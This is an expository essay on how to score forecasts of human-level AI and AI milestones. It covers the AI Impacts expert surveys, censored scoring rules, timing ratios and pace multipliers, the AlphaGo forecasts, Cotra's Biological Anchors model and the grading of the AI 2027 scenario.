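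The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers used a much more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom had. It defined high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the team changed the definition partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The median date was later than those in the earlier surveys, which ranged from 2035 to 2050, as one would expect if the new event was harder to achieve.

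### One survey, seven dates

People quote the 2016 survey's date for HLMI as 2056, 2058 or 2061, and all three come from the same set of answers. Other versions exist too:

| Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2056 | Median answer of those asked for a year: 40 years from 2016 |
| 2057 | The same answer, as the survey team printed it |
| 2058 | A 2022 re-analysis of both versions of the question |
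| 2061 | The original analysis of both versions |
| 2062 | Only the 49 people whom researchers asked again in 2019 |
| 2106 | Median answer for "all occupations": 90 years from 2016 |
| 2138 | The original analysis for "all occupations" |

As with the milestones, the answers differed between the two versions of the question. People who were asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while those who were asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance. Any method that combines the two versions will therefore tend to put the 50% date later than 2056.

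The averaged curves of Grace and colleagues reach 50% probability in 2061. Two numbers define each respondent's curve, so *Forecasting AI Progress* took the median of each number across all respondents and drew one curve from the two medians. That curve reaches 50% in 2058. The three-year difference comes from the method of combining the curves, since both results use the same responses.

The 77-year gap between 2061 and 2138 matters a great deal, though a spread of a few years hardly matters for dates this far away. The 2061 date is for HLMI. For the 2138 date, the survey asked a smaller group when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task this well should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for full automatability should be no later than the date for HLMI.

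The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before these respondents gave a date for all occupations, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily have pushed the final answer later. The answers were still inconsistent, because the median date for one of the last occupations was 100 years away, ten years later than the median date for all occupations.

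Grace and colleagues also point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who feared a war could reasonably give a later date for occupations, but only a very long war would explain the gap. Alexander thinks many respondents had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. That seems the most likely explanation, since the gap is just as odd among people who had no reason to mislead anyone.

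The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations persisted in the 2023 survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations under the original method. When Adamczewski combined the two questions and used medians instead of averages, he got 2073. He has very little confidence that medians are the better choice, and he recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that the earlier date, for tasks, had received far more publicity than the later one.

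His charts show that respondents did not agree about occupations. When asked about 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gave full automation almost no chance and another thought it nearly certain, so a combined forecast in the middle represents few of them. Respondents in 2016 were also divided. Those whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those whose first degree was from North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of all respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

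Scorers should grade individual forecasters where the data allow it. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, but the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, so a good score for the experts' averaged forecast is weak evidence that a typical expert forecast well.

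### Scoring "not yet"

The log score with a horizon can handle an event that hasn't happened, if the scorer uses the checking date $h$ as the horizon. The penalty for a censored forecast is then

$$S_h=-\ln\big(1-F(h)\big),$$

so the forecast earns credit for whatever probability it gave to "not yet".

In the invented case, a fifth of B's range has passed by the start of 2024, a year before the event, so B's penalty is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. C's range hasn't begun, so C has no penalty, and neither does N, which puts both ahead of B. The order reverses when the event happens, because C and N had both ruled that date out.

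The CRPS behaves the same way. If scoring stops at the start of 2024, B has a penalty of 0.05 years and C has none, though C's complete score is much worse than B's.

The rule is still proper, because forecasters don't know in advance whether the event will happen by $h$. But anyone who scores them before the event happens can observe only that it didn't happen by $h$, and the best possible report for that outcome is $F(h)=0$. Forecasts of later dates therefore tend to get better interim scores, and a forecast of "never" gets the best.

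Technical work on scoring forecasts of the timing of events that have not yet happened includes *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* and the fixed-horizon rules of Taggart and colleagues. Averaging scores over many events solves the problem, because some events happen before the horizon and forecasters who ruled that out score worse. Human-level AI is a single event that may never happen, so its forecasts cannot be averaged this way.

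The forecasts from the 2010s show how strong the effect is. The table gives values for 2026, found by linear interpolation between the dates people gave. The last column shows the results if a single event satisfying every definition arrived a year later.

| Forecast | Chance by 2026 | Penalty for "not yet" | Penalty if it came a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 42% | 0.54 | 3.2 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 19% | 0.21 | 3.8 |
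| 2016 survey, every task | 11% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 2016 survey, all occupations | 5% | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| "Never" | 0% | 0 | infinite |

Legg comes last in the interim scores, but if the event arrives a year later, he comes first and the whole order reverses. The interim scores only rank the forecasts by how late their predicted dates were.

Interim scores still provide a little evidence. Legg gave a 58% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2026, while someone who said "never" gave it 100%. If you had trusted the two forecasts equally in 2011, fifteen years without human-level AI should shift your trust to 63% for "never" and 37% for Legg's. This mild shift leaves out everything else that happened. Legg's penalty would be the same 0.54 if AI research had stopped in 2011 and machines still couldn't write a sentence. Nobody would judge his forecast the same way in that world, so scorers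 look for other signs of which forecast is likely to prove right.

### Does success on nearer milestones carry over?

One option is to judge forecasters by their predictions about narrower tasks whose outcomes are already known. Someone who understands what drives progress should do better on both these tasks and human-level AI. Grace and colleagues expected their milestones to provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts. But each researcher answered for only four randomly chosen tasks, which is too few to reliably separate skill from luck. If all 352 had guessed, with an even chance of being right each time, about 22 would have got all four right.

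Comparing whole groups is more informative. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did fairly well on the tasks they expected AI to be able to do by 2023. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same questions to 738 researchers from the same two conferences, and Alexander reports that they did much worse. By the time he graded their forecasts in 2023, AI had achieved nine tasks sooner than they expected and none later. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, could do five tasks that they had predicted were four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

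The nine-to-nothing count is partly a result of grading the forecasts so early. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a forecast could only be too slow or undecided. Stronger evidence of a problem is that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. If the group were well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 tasks, on average, would be done before their 10% dates. The good record of 2016 didn't hold when much the same kind of people answered the same questions six years later, so it would be optimistic to expect it to hold for a harder question and a date in the 2060s.

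Long-range milestones would be a closer test. In 2016, only three tasks had raw medians more than twenty years away: publishable theorems, the Putnam competition and a bestselling novel. Only the Putnam forecast can be scored reasonably clearly, and it was about 25 years too slow. This result is suggestive, but its bias is the opposite of that in interim scores of HLMI forecasts. A forecast of 2051 can be settled by 2026 only if it was too slow, because one that was too fast would still be open in 2052.

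HLMI also differs from any single milestone because it requires every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If a forecaster gives machines a 50% chance of doing each of ten unrelated tasks by 2030, the chance that they can do all ten by then is about 0.1%. Real tasks are related, since one new system may solve many of them, so a forecaster has to judge how closely they are linked, and a good record on essays and poker doesn't show that someone can do this.

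The surveyed researchers seem to have treated milestones and human-level AI as separate questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared its 2019 respondents with those of 2016 and found that the date for AI writing a bestselling novel had moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for human-level AI had moved only from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 definition was easier, requiring only 90% of economically relevant tasks. If a 25-year change in a writing milestone barely affects people's date for human-level AI, accuracy on the milestone is probably weak evidence of accuracy on the date.

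Sarma and colleagues note that experts cannot yet have a track record on AGI. An expert's record on AI milestones can help a scorer choose whom to ask about the next milestone of a similar kind and distance away, but it's a poor substitute for a score on HLMI.

### What people changed their minds about

Revisions are the other candidate. If experts once said 2061 and now say 2042, it is tempting to conclude that the old date was 19 years too slow. These are the combined dates for a 50% chance in four rounds of the AI Impacts survey:

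| Asked in | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives slightly different dates for two of these forecasts, 2060 for tasks in the 2022 survey and 2136 for occupations in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, but the table's dates for that round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. These newest figures were already about 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

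Reports of these changes often confuse the predicted date with the expected wait. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait did fall from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had simply passed, so the predicted date moved only two years earlier. Portfolio likewise reports that the wait shrank from 45 years to 18, a drop of 27 years, though the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

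Most of the change came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four conferences and journals added in 2023 answered much like those from the original two, so the change in respondents probably doesn't explain it. The latest round is harder to judge because only 10% of the people invited replied and, according to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

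The dates in the two columns don't always move in the same direction. From 2016 to 2022, the date for every task moved two years earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. Anyone who treats a revision as proof that the earlier forecast was wrong would have to conclude that the researchers of 2016 predicted nearly the same event both slightly too late and far too early.

Following the same people over time would be better, and *Forecasting AI Progress* did this for 49 respondents from 2016 by surveying them again in 2019. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they had become more doubtful. But it also doesn't support the idea that the experts were already correcting a forecast that was too slow.

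### Dates that keep receding

The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts tend to place human-level AI about thirty years away, no matter when people make them. This pattern is called Platt's law. Müller and Bostrom mention the same habit with 25 years. Alexander suggests it occurs because thirty years is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody asks which current research will get there.

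This gives a simple test. Suppose people predict the date $D_1$ when asked in year $y_1$ and $D_2$ when asked in year $y_2$. The rate at which the date recedes is

$$r=\frac{D_2-D_1}{y_2-y_1}.$$

A forecaster who always names the same year has $r=0$, and one who follows Platt's law has $r=1$. If the predicted year moves earlier with each new forecast, $r$ is negative.

Legg's forecast has stayed at 2028 since 2011, so his $r$ is zero. The combined HLMI date has an $r$ of $-0.3$ from 2016 to 2022 and a far more negative one after that, so it doesn't follow Platt's law. The 49 people asked twice have an $r$ of about 4, because their date moved about four years later for each year that passed.

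Alexander applied the test to the 32 milestones. Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift was three years later. Three years of shift over six years gives $r=0.5$, halfway between a fixed date and Platt's law. He used the median because three tasks had moved much earlier and pulled the mean shift down to about one year. These were theorems (29 years earlier), the Putnam (24) and the bestselling novel (14). In his table, 27 of the 32 dates moved later, seven of them by six years or more.

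Alexander takes $r=0$ as the ideal unless people learn something new, but going six years without the event is new information. At the start of 2016, B's median was 2030. By the start of 2024, the event has not happened, so B's remaining probability covers 2024 to 2040 and the median is 2032. The median has moved back two years in eight, which gives $r=0.25$ even though B hasn't changed their mind about anything.

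How fast an honest forecaster's date should recede depends on how they think progress happens. Suppose someone said "in about a decade" in 2014 and nothing had happened by 2020. On the insight reading, which assumes a constant chance of success each year, their median is still ten years away, so it has receded by the full six years. On the grind reading, which expects steady work to solve the problem, it has receded by only about 1.3 years. So $r$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 through no fault of the forecaster, and Alexander's 0.5 is well inside that range.

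This excuse doesn't cover tasks that machines had already done or were about to do. Alexander's 2016 table lists eleven tasks as achieved by 2023. The 2022 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for ten of them, and the median change was 4.5 years, compared with 3 years for tasks that remained undone. A lack of progress can't explain the later dates, because there had been progress. For these tasks, his suspicion that people give whatever wait sounds sensible looks well founded.

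The same eleven tasks show that revisions are an unreliable guide to the truth. For ten of them, the new date was further from the actual date than the old one had been. The exception was Python code, whose date improved by a year. Outside this group, the 2022 respondents moved the Putnam date from 2051 to 2027, which was much closer to the actual date. Dates also improved for some tasks such as laundry, but their old dates had already passed, so almost any new date would have been better.

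### Why a new consensus doesn't refute the old one

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what happened, so a revised forecast can't be used to score an earlier one. People who expect HLMI in 2042 know more about AI than people did in 2016, which is a good reason to prefer their date, but they don't know when HLMI will arrive either.

Even a perfect forecaster would revise. Suppose that someone in 2016 gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040, and that a research result due in 2023 will settle much of the question. If it succeeds, the right probability will be 60%, and if it fails, zero, with both outcomes equally likely. In 2023 the result succeeds and the forecaster moves to 60%. The earlier 30% was still the correct number for 2016, because it was the average of the two places where the forecast could end up. In general, for a forecaster who uses all the evidence,

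$$E\big[\,P_{\text{later}}\mid \text{what is known now}\,\big]=P_{\text{now}}.$$

If you expect to give a higher probability next year, you should give it today.

Revisions in a predictable direction can count against a forecaster. Someone who raises the same probability every year is probably reacting too slowly to the news. The HLMI dates fit that pattern, moving earlier in all three steps from 2016 to 2024. But if each step were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The dates for all occupations moved later once and then earlier twice. Different people also answered in each round. They all read the same news, so their agreement in 2023 is weaker evidence than thousands of independent judgments would be.

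If HLMI arrives in 2030, the 2016 date of 2061 was 31 years too late and the 2024 date of 2042 was 12 years too late, so the revision improved the forecast. If HLMI arrives in 2061, the 2016 date was exactly right and the revision made the forecast worse. The 2016 date will have the smaller error in years if HLMI arrives after the middle of 2051.

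## Separating direction, timing and size of error

C's CRPS of 7.7 years in the invented case shows that C forecast badly, but not whether C expected the event too early or too late, or why. A report card keeps that information by separately recording which side of a named reference forecast the forecaster was on, how the actual wait compared with the predicted one, how large the error was, and what reasons the forecaster gave.

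The comparison of waits is the *timing ratio*:

$$\text{timing ratio}=\frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{predicted wait}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too slow, and a ratio above 1 means it was too fast. In the invented case, the forecasts date from the start of 2016 and the event came nine years later. B's median was 14 years away, so B's ratio is 9/14, or 0.64. C's median was 20 years away, so C's ratio is 9/20, or 0.45. N expected nothing before 2100, so N's ratio is at most 9/84, or 0.11.

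| Entry | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, against "start of 2033" | right | wrong | wrong |
| Timing ratio | 0.64 | 0.45 | at most 0.11 |
| Size of error | 5 years | 11 years | at least 75 years |
| Reasons | none given | none given | none given |

All three forecasts were too slow, but only B was on the right side of 2033. C and N get the same mark for direction, though N's ratio is at most a quarter of C's.

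Some forecasts predict a test score or a quantity instead of a date. For these, a scorer can use the *pace multiplier*, which divides the progress that happened by the progress that somebody predicted for the same period:

$$m=\frac{x_{\text{actual}}-x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{predicted}}-x_{\text{start}}}.$$

If progress is steady, the pace multiplier is 1 divided by the timing ratio. If someone predicts that a program will gain 100 points in ten years and it gains them in five, the forecast has a timing ratio of 0.5 and a pace multiplier of 2. The two numbers are easy to mix up because a forecast that was too slow has a low timing ratio but a high pace multiplier.

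A forecaster's reasons are the hardest part of a forecast to grade, but only they can explain the error. When a forecast extends a trend, a scorer can check the quantity and the growth rate the forecaster named.

### Ten years for Go

In 2014, Nick Bostrom and Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone, each forecast that a computer would beat the best Go players in about ten years. Bostrom's estimate, in his book *Superintelligence*, assumed that programs would keep improving at their recent yearly rate. Coulom gave his in *Wired*. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years later.

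The timing ratio depends on which match counts. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and AI Impacts also record its win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in 2017. Counting from the middle of 2014, the ratio stays below 0.3 for all three:

| Match | Date | Actual wait | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 1.3 years | 0.13 |
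| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 2.9 years | 0.29 |

Direction is harder to grade, because nobody had properly measured the consensus. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) reports that most AI researchers thought mastering Go could take close to a decade. If that is true, Bostrom and Coulom were repeating the reference forecast, so they get no mark for direction.

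Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, doubted there was such a consensus. He knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, and he had evidence that experts disagreed. In 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most, which proved more accurate than Coulom's forecast.

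Bowling gave five years as an upper limit, and he was right that it wouldn't take longer. Recording his answer as a plain "five years" would give him a timing ratio of about 0.2, nearly as bad as Coulom's.

Extending the yearly gain mainly left out the possibility that a large company would take up the problem. Go programs had improved at their usual rate while small teams worked on them with modest computers. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage couldn't find another Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors.

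In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. On the smallest set-up, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Brundage concluded that it was unclear how much better AlphaGo would have been on equal hardware.

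The trend was also less smooth than a yearly rate suggests. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* links the jumps to a new search method in 2006 and neural networks from late 2014, as well as to faster processors and corporate money. Chess was also a poor guide to how fast Go programs would improve. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* contrasts AlphaGo's rise with that of Deep Blue, which an IBM team worked on for more than a decade and which lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 before beating him in 1997.

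Alex Champandard recalled a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first win, where specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. A better forecast would have given two dates, one assuming the current level of effort and a much earlier one assuming a big corporate project.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. It took about five, so his timing ratio is 1.25, slightly too fast. But Brundage notes that the trend then slowed, and that Yamashita would probably have moved his date later if he had redone the calculation around 2015. His forecast was close partly because he foresaw neither the slowdown nor DeepMind's investment, and the two offset each other. It should therefore score very well on timing but lower on reasoning.

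### Why events that have happened make forecasters look too slow

Go is a single event, so its timing ratio of 0.17 could be bad luck. An average over many events would depend less on luck, but it is biased, sometimes badly, if it includes only events that have already happened.

The Putnam forecast shows how strong the effect is. It predicted a wait of 35 years, so judges could settle it by 2026 only if it was too slow. The actual wait was about nine and a half years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was 0.27. If an event with a predicted wait of 35 years happens within ten years of the survey, its ratio must be below 10/35, or 0.29.

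The bias affects perfect forecasters as well. Suppose that someone forecasts many events, each with a constant yearly chance of happening, and always states the correct median. In the long run, half of the timing ratios will be below 1 and half above. A scorer who checks after ten years and looks only at the events that have happened will see something else:

| Predicted wait | Events that happen within ten years | Median timing ratio of those events |
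|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 0.68 |
| 10 years | 50% | 0.42 |
| 35 years | 18% | 0.14 |

On the 35-year events, this perfect forecaster seems to expect waits seven times too long.

The same thing happens with the fifteen tasks in the 2016 survey that had a raw median of ten years. AI had achieved six of them by the 2023 gradings, after about seven years, so none of the six could have a ratio much above 0.7, and averaging only those six makes the researchers' forecasts look too slow. The other nine had not been achieved by then, so their ratios are censored and known only to be at least about 0.7.

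It is fairer to compare the number of tasks that had happened by then with the number expected if ten years was the right median. With a constant yearly chance, $15\,(1-2^{-0.7})$, or 5.8, of the fifteen tasks should have happened. With the "grind" curve used earlier, under which very early success is unlikely, the expected number is 3.8. Six had happened, so the researchers' forecasts were either about right or somewhat too slow, depending on how progress works. Either way, the forecasts look better than they do when judged by the average of the six.

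When the predicted waits differ, a scorer can still use the censored forecasts, because each of them supplies a lower bound. Here are five invented forecasts checked after ten years:

| Predicted wait | What happened | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | done after 9 years | 0.26 |
| 20 years | not yet | at least 0.5 |
| 10 years | done after 6 years | 0.6 |
| 8 years | done after 8 years | 1.0 |
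| 5 years | not yet | at least 2 |

The three known ratios average 0.62, which suggests that the forecaster was much too slow. To include the other two, the scorer can estimate the share of forecasts with a ratio above any value $\rho$:

$$S(\rho)=\prod_{\rho_i\le\rho}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_i}\right).$$

Each $\rho_i$ is the ratio for an event that has happened, and $n_i$ is the number of forecasts whose ratio is known to be at least $\rho_i$. Medical statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

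At 0.26, all five forecasts are still counted, so the share above that value is 4/5, or 80%. The 20-year forecast leaves the count at 0.5 because its final ratio is still unknown. At 0.6, three forecasts remain, and the share falls to $0.8\times 2/3$, or 53%. At 1.0, two remain, and the share falls to 27%. The estimated share first drops below half at a ratio of 1.0, so the median forecast was about right.

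This method assumes that forecasts that drop out early would have turned out like those still in the running. This may be false because long forecasts drop out at the lowest ratios, and forecasters may make different mistakes about distant events than about near ones. The Putnam result is some evidence that they do, so it is safer to group forecasts by predicted wait.

The scorer also needs to check every event as of the same date, because updating only the tasks that make the news reintroduces the bias. For example, the Putnam task got a new verdict in December 2025 because a company announced a result, while the last careful gradings of Lego assembly date from 2023.

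For forecasters who predicted short waits, a simpler remedy is to choose forecasts by their predicted date rather than by what happened. If the medians are right, about half of the events with median dates up to a given day should have happened by then. In Levermore's grading of the 2016 survey, the median date had passed for eight tasks, and four of them had been done. His test with longer and shorter waits also avoided the bias, because it scored all 32 tasks at one date.

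### Years, ratios and percentage points

Which forecast was further off can depend on whether the error is measured in years or as a timing ratio. The Putnam forecast was off by about 25 years and the Go forecasts by only about eight, but the Go forecasts had the worse timing ratio, at 0.17 against 0.27 for Putnam. The error in years matters more to somebody who had to plan around the date, while the ratio is better for judging whether forecasters understood how fast a field was moving.

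A plain average of ratios can be misleading. Two forecasts with ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally wrong in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25, which makes the forecasts look too fast overall. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1. Ratios also exaggerate errors in very short forecasts. An event that takes two weeks instead of one has a ratio of 2, but the extra week usually doesn't matter.

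Benchmarks scored out of 100% raise a different problem. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the remaining errors, while moving from 50% to 51% barely changes them, yet both are gains of one percentage point. Log-odds account for this. If a system gets a fraction $p$ of the questions right, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which rise by 0.70 for the move from 98% to 99% and by 0.04 for the move from 50% to 51%.

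A real example comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the scenario predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The table compares this forecast with the 2021 forecast for MMLU and an invented case near the ceiling.

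| Benchmark | Start | Predicted | Actual | Pace multiplier in points | Pace multiplier in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Invented | 90% | 99% | 97% | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Measuring error in log-odds instead of percentage points makes little difference in the middle of the range but a large difference near the top, where log-odds can also mislead. If 3% of a benchmark's questions have faulty answer keys, a perfect system may score only 97%, and log-odds will heavily penalize a forecaster who predicted 99% for a gap that the answer keys caused.

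For SWE-bench, the choice of scale matters much less than the choice of score. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, the same model that scored 74.5% elsewhere, probably because of different test conditions. Using the higher score raises the pace multiplier, measured in percentage points, from 0.19 to 0.62. The paper also reports 82% for a newer model at the end of September, and calls being three points short and one month late "remarkably close". But the forecast was for a gain of only 13 points in about five months, so the score was still short by almost a quarter of the predicted gain after a delay of a fifth of the predicted wait.

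### Cotra's model: growth that was too slow

A logarithmic scale is also right for quantities that multiply each year, such as the computing power used to train AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built Biological Anchors, the best-known model based on training compute, to estimate when AI would match human abilities.

The first half of her method estimates how many basic calculations it would take to train such an AI, using several guesses based on biology. One guess is based on the human brain, and another counts all the calculations in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about $10^{45}$. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$. The second half estimates how quickly *effective compute* grows. Open Philanthropy define this as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so one calculation with 2025 software might be worth ten with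 2020 software. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount needed for training, which was in the early 2050s for Cotra's weighted average of the guesses.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the model in 2026. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but figures from Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, put the growth at 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%.

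It is tempting to say that growth was three times as fast as she expected. On a logarithmic scale, the pace multiplier is

$$\frac{\ln 10.7}{\ln 3.6}\approx 1.85,$$

so effective compute covered the distance to any target a little less than twice as fast. On the same scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap. The errors add up quickly either way, since five years of growth at 3.6-fold gives a factor of about 600, and five years at 10.7-fold gives about 140,000.

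Cotra's low figure came mainly from a paper on image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a gain of almost 70% a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to an AI that doesn't exist yet. Alexander explains that later research supported assuming faster progress instead. Researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy tasks, such as matching the 2012 program, and progress on hard tasks can be ten times faster. But even the unadjusted figure would have raised her total only to about 4.7-fold a year.

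Alexander says that with Epoch's figures the date moves to 2030. That result comes from John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), which recalculated a later model by Tom Davidson, not Cotra's. Besides changing the growth rate, Crox lowered the computation required for AI able to do all economic tasks from Davidson's assumed $10^{36}$ effective calculations to $2\times10^{32}$. Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked forward from there to the lower figure.

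| Change to Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is later than the date in the last row because he then allowed for slower growth in spending and averaged three scenarios, whose dates range from 2026 to 2035.

Faster growth removes about five years if it is the first change but only about three if it comes after the lower requirement, so nobody can say exactly how much of the error came from the growth rate. On Crox's numbers, though, faster growth alone isn't enough to reach 2030. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's model very close to today's forecasts. That may be true of her model, but Crox's calculation doesn't show it.

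Cotra's date doesn't have a final timing ratio yet either. About six of the predicted 33 years have passed, so the ratio is at least 0.18. Alexander calls her conclusion twenty years too late based on what people now expect, rather than on an outcome.

### AI 2027: progress that was slower than the scenario

*AI 2027* mostly predicted progress that was too fast, whereas Cotra's growth rate was too slow. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Applying the lesson of Cotra's error by moving every date earlier would have made this scenario less accurate.

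The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging over categories, so that computing power counts only once, gives 58–66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers categories because it cares more about what AI can do with computing power than about how much of it companies have. That seems reasonable, though the team decided this while grading.

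The combined figure also hides large differences. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had companies reaching that level in June. Measured from the scenario's publication in April, the timing ratio is between two and three.

The speedup that AI gives to AI research was furthest behind, partly because the team had overestimated it when they wrote the scenario. Their later estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. To see how such an error affects a pace multiplier, suppose forecasters think AI already makes researchers 20% faster and predict 40% by the end of the year, but the true figures are 0% at the start and 20% at the end. Measured from their mistaken starting point, there was no progress, so the multiplier is 0. Measured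 from the true starting point, AI gained 20 of the 40 points needed, so the multiplier is 0.5. But the forecasters predicted the 20-point gain correctly, and their only error was in estimating the starting level.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found a pace of 70–90%, with 75% as their working figure. The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI progress sped up, because their method had also changed. They had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench was one of the worst misses. They had also split their estimate of the research speedup into separate estimates for public and internal systems. A like-for-like comparison would apply the new method to the early 2026 data too.

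A score for *AI 2027* doesn't measure the accuracy of each author's own forecast. The scenario had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, while co-author Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. If AI reaches it in 2029, the scenario's date will have been too early and Lifland's median slightly too late.

### Diagnosis or excuse?

Anyone can rescue a failed forecast by changing one of its assumptions afterward. Changing an assumption helps explain why the forecast failed if the forecaster had already stated how that assumption affects the date, and if somebody has since measured its correct value without looking at what date it produces.

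Cotra's growth rate passes fairly well. She published the calculation and let readers change its numbers, so anyone can calculate the effect of faster algorithms. She also wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Before the outcome was clear, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that this part relied on a single paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster. Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress is independent of her date, although such progress is much harder to measure than physical computing power.

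Crox's lower requirement is a weaker diagnosis. He calls this change the more debatable one, and it depends on a 2.5% figure that is a judgment about what AI could do in 2024. Others could reasonably have chosen 1% or 10%.

Cotra's critics also disagree with Alexander most about the computing requirement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating it was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander replies, in effect, that her extreme guesses cancelled out and left an average close to the most plausible one. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody will know how much computing power human-level AI needs until somebody builds it. A scorer can firmly mark only one part of the model as too low, the growth rate.

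A good explanation of why a forecast was wrong doesn't improve its original score. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn had criticised it for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made the range of dates too narrow. If Cotra knew that one of her main inputs was little more than a guess, she should have shown that with a wider range.

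Go forecasters who say they didn't anticipate Google's effort are in a weaker position than Cotra. Their explanation is true, but effort wasn't an input to their forecasts, so we can't correct it and recalculate the date. The explanation accounts for the miss without showing that they understood anything about Go beyond its recent trend.

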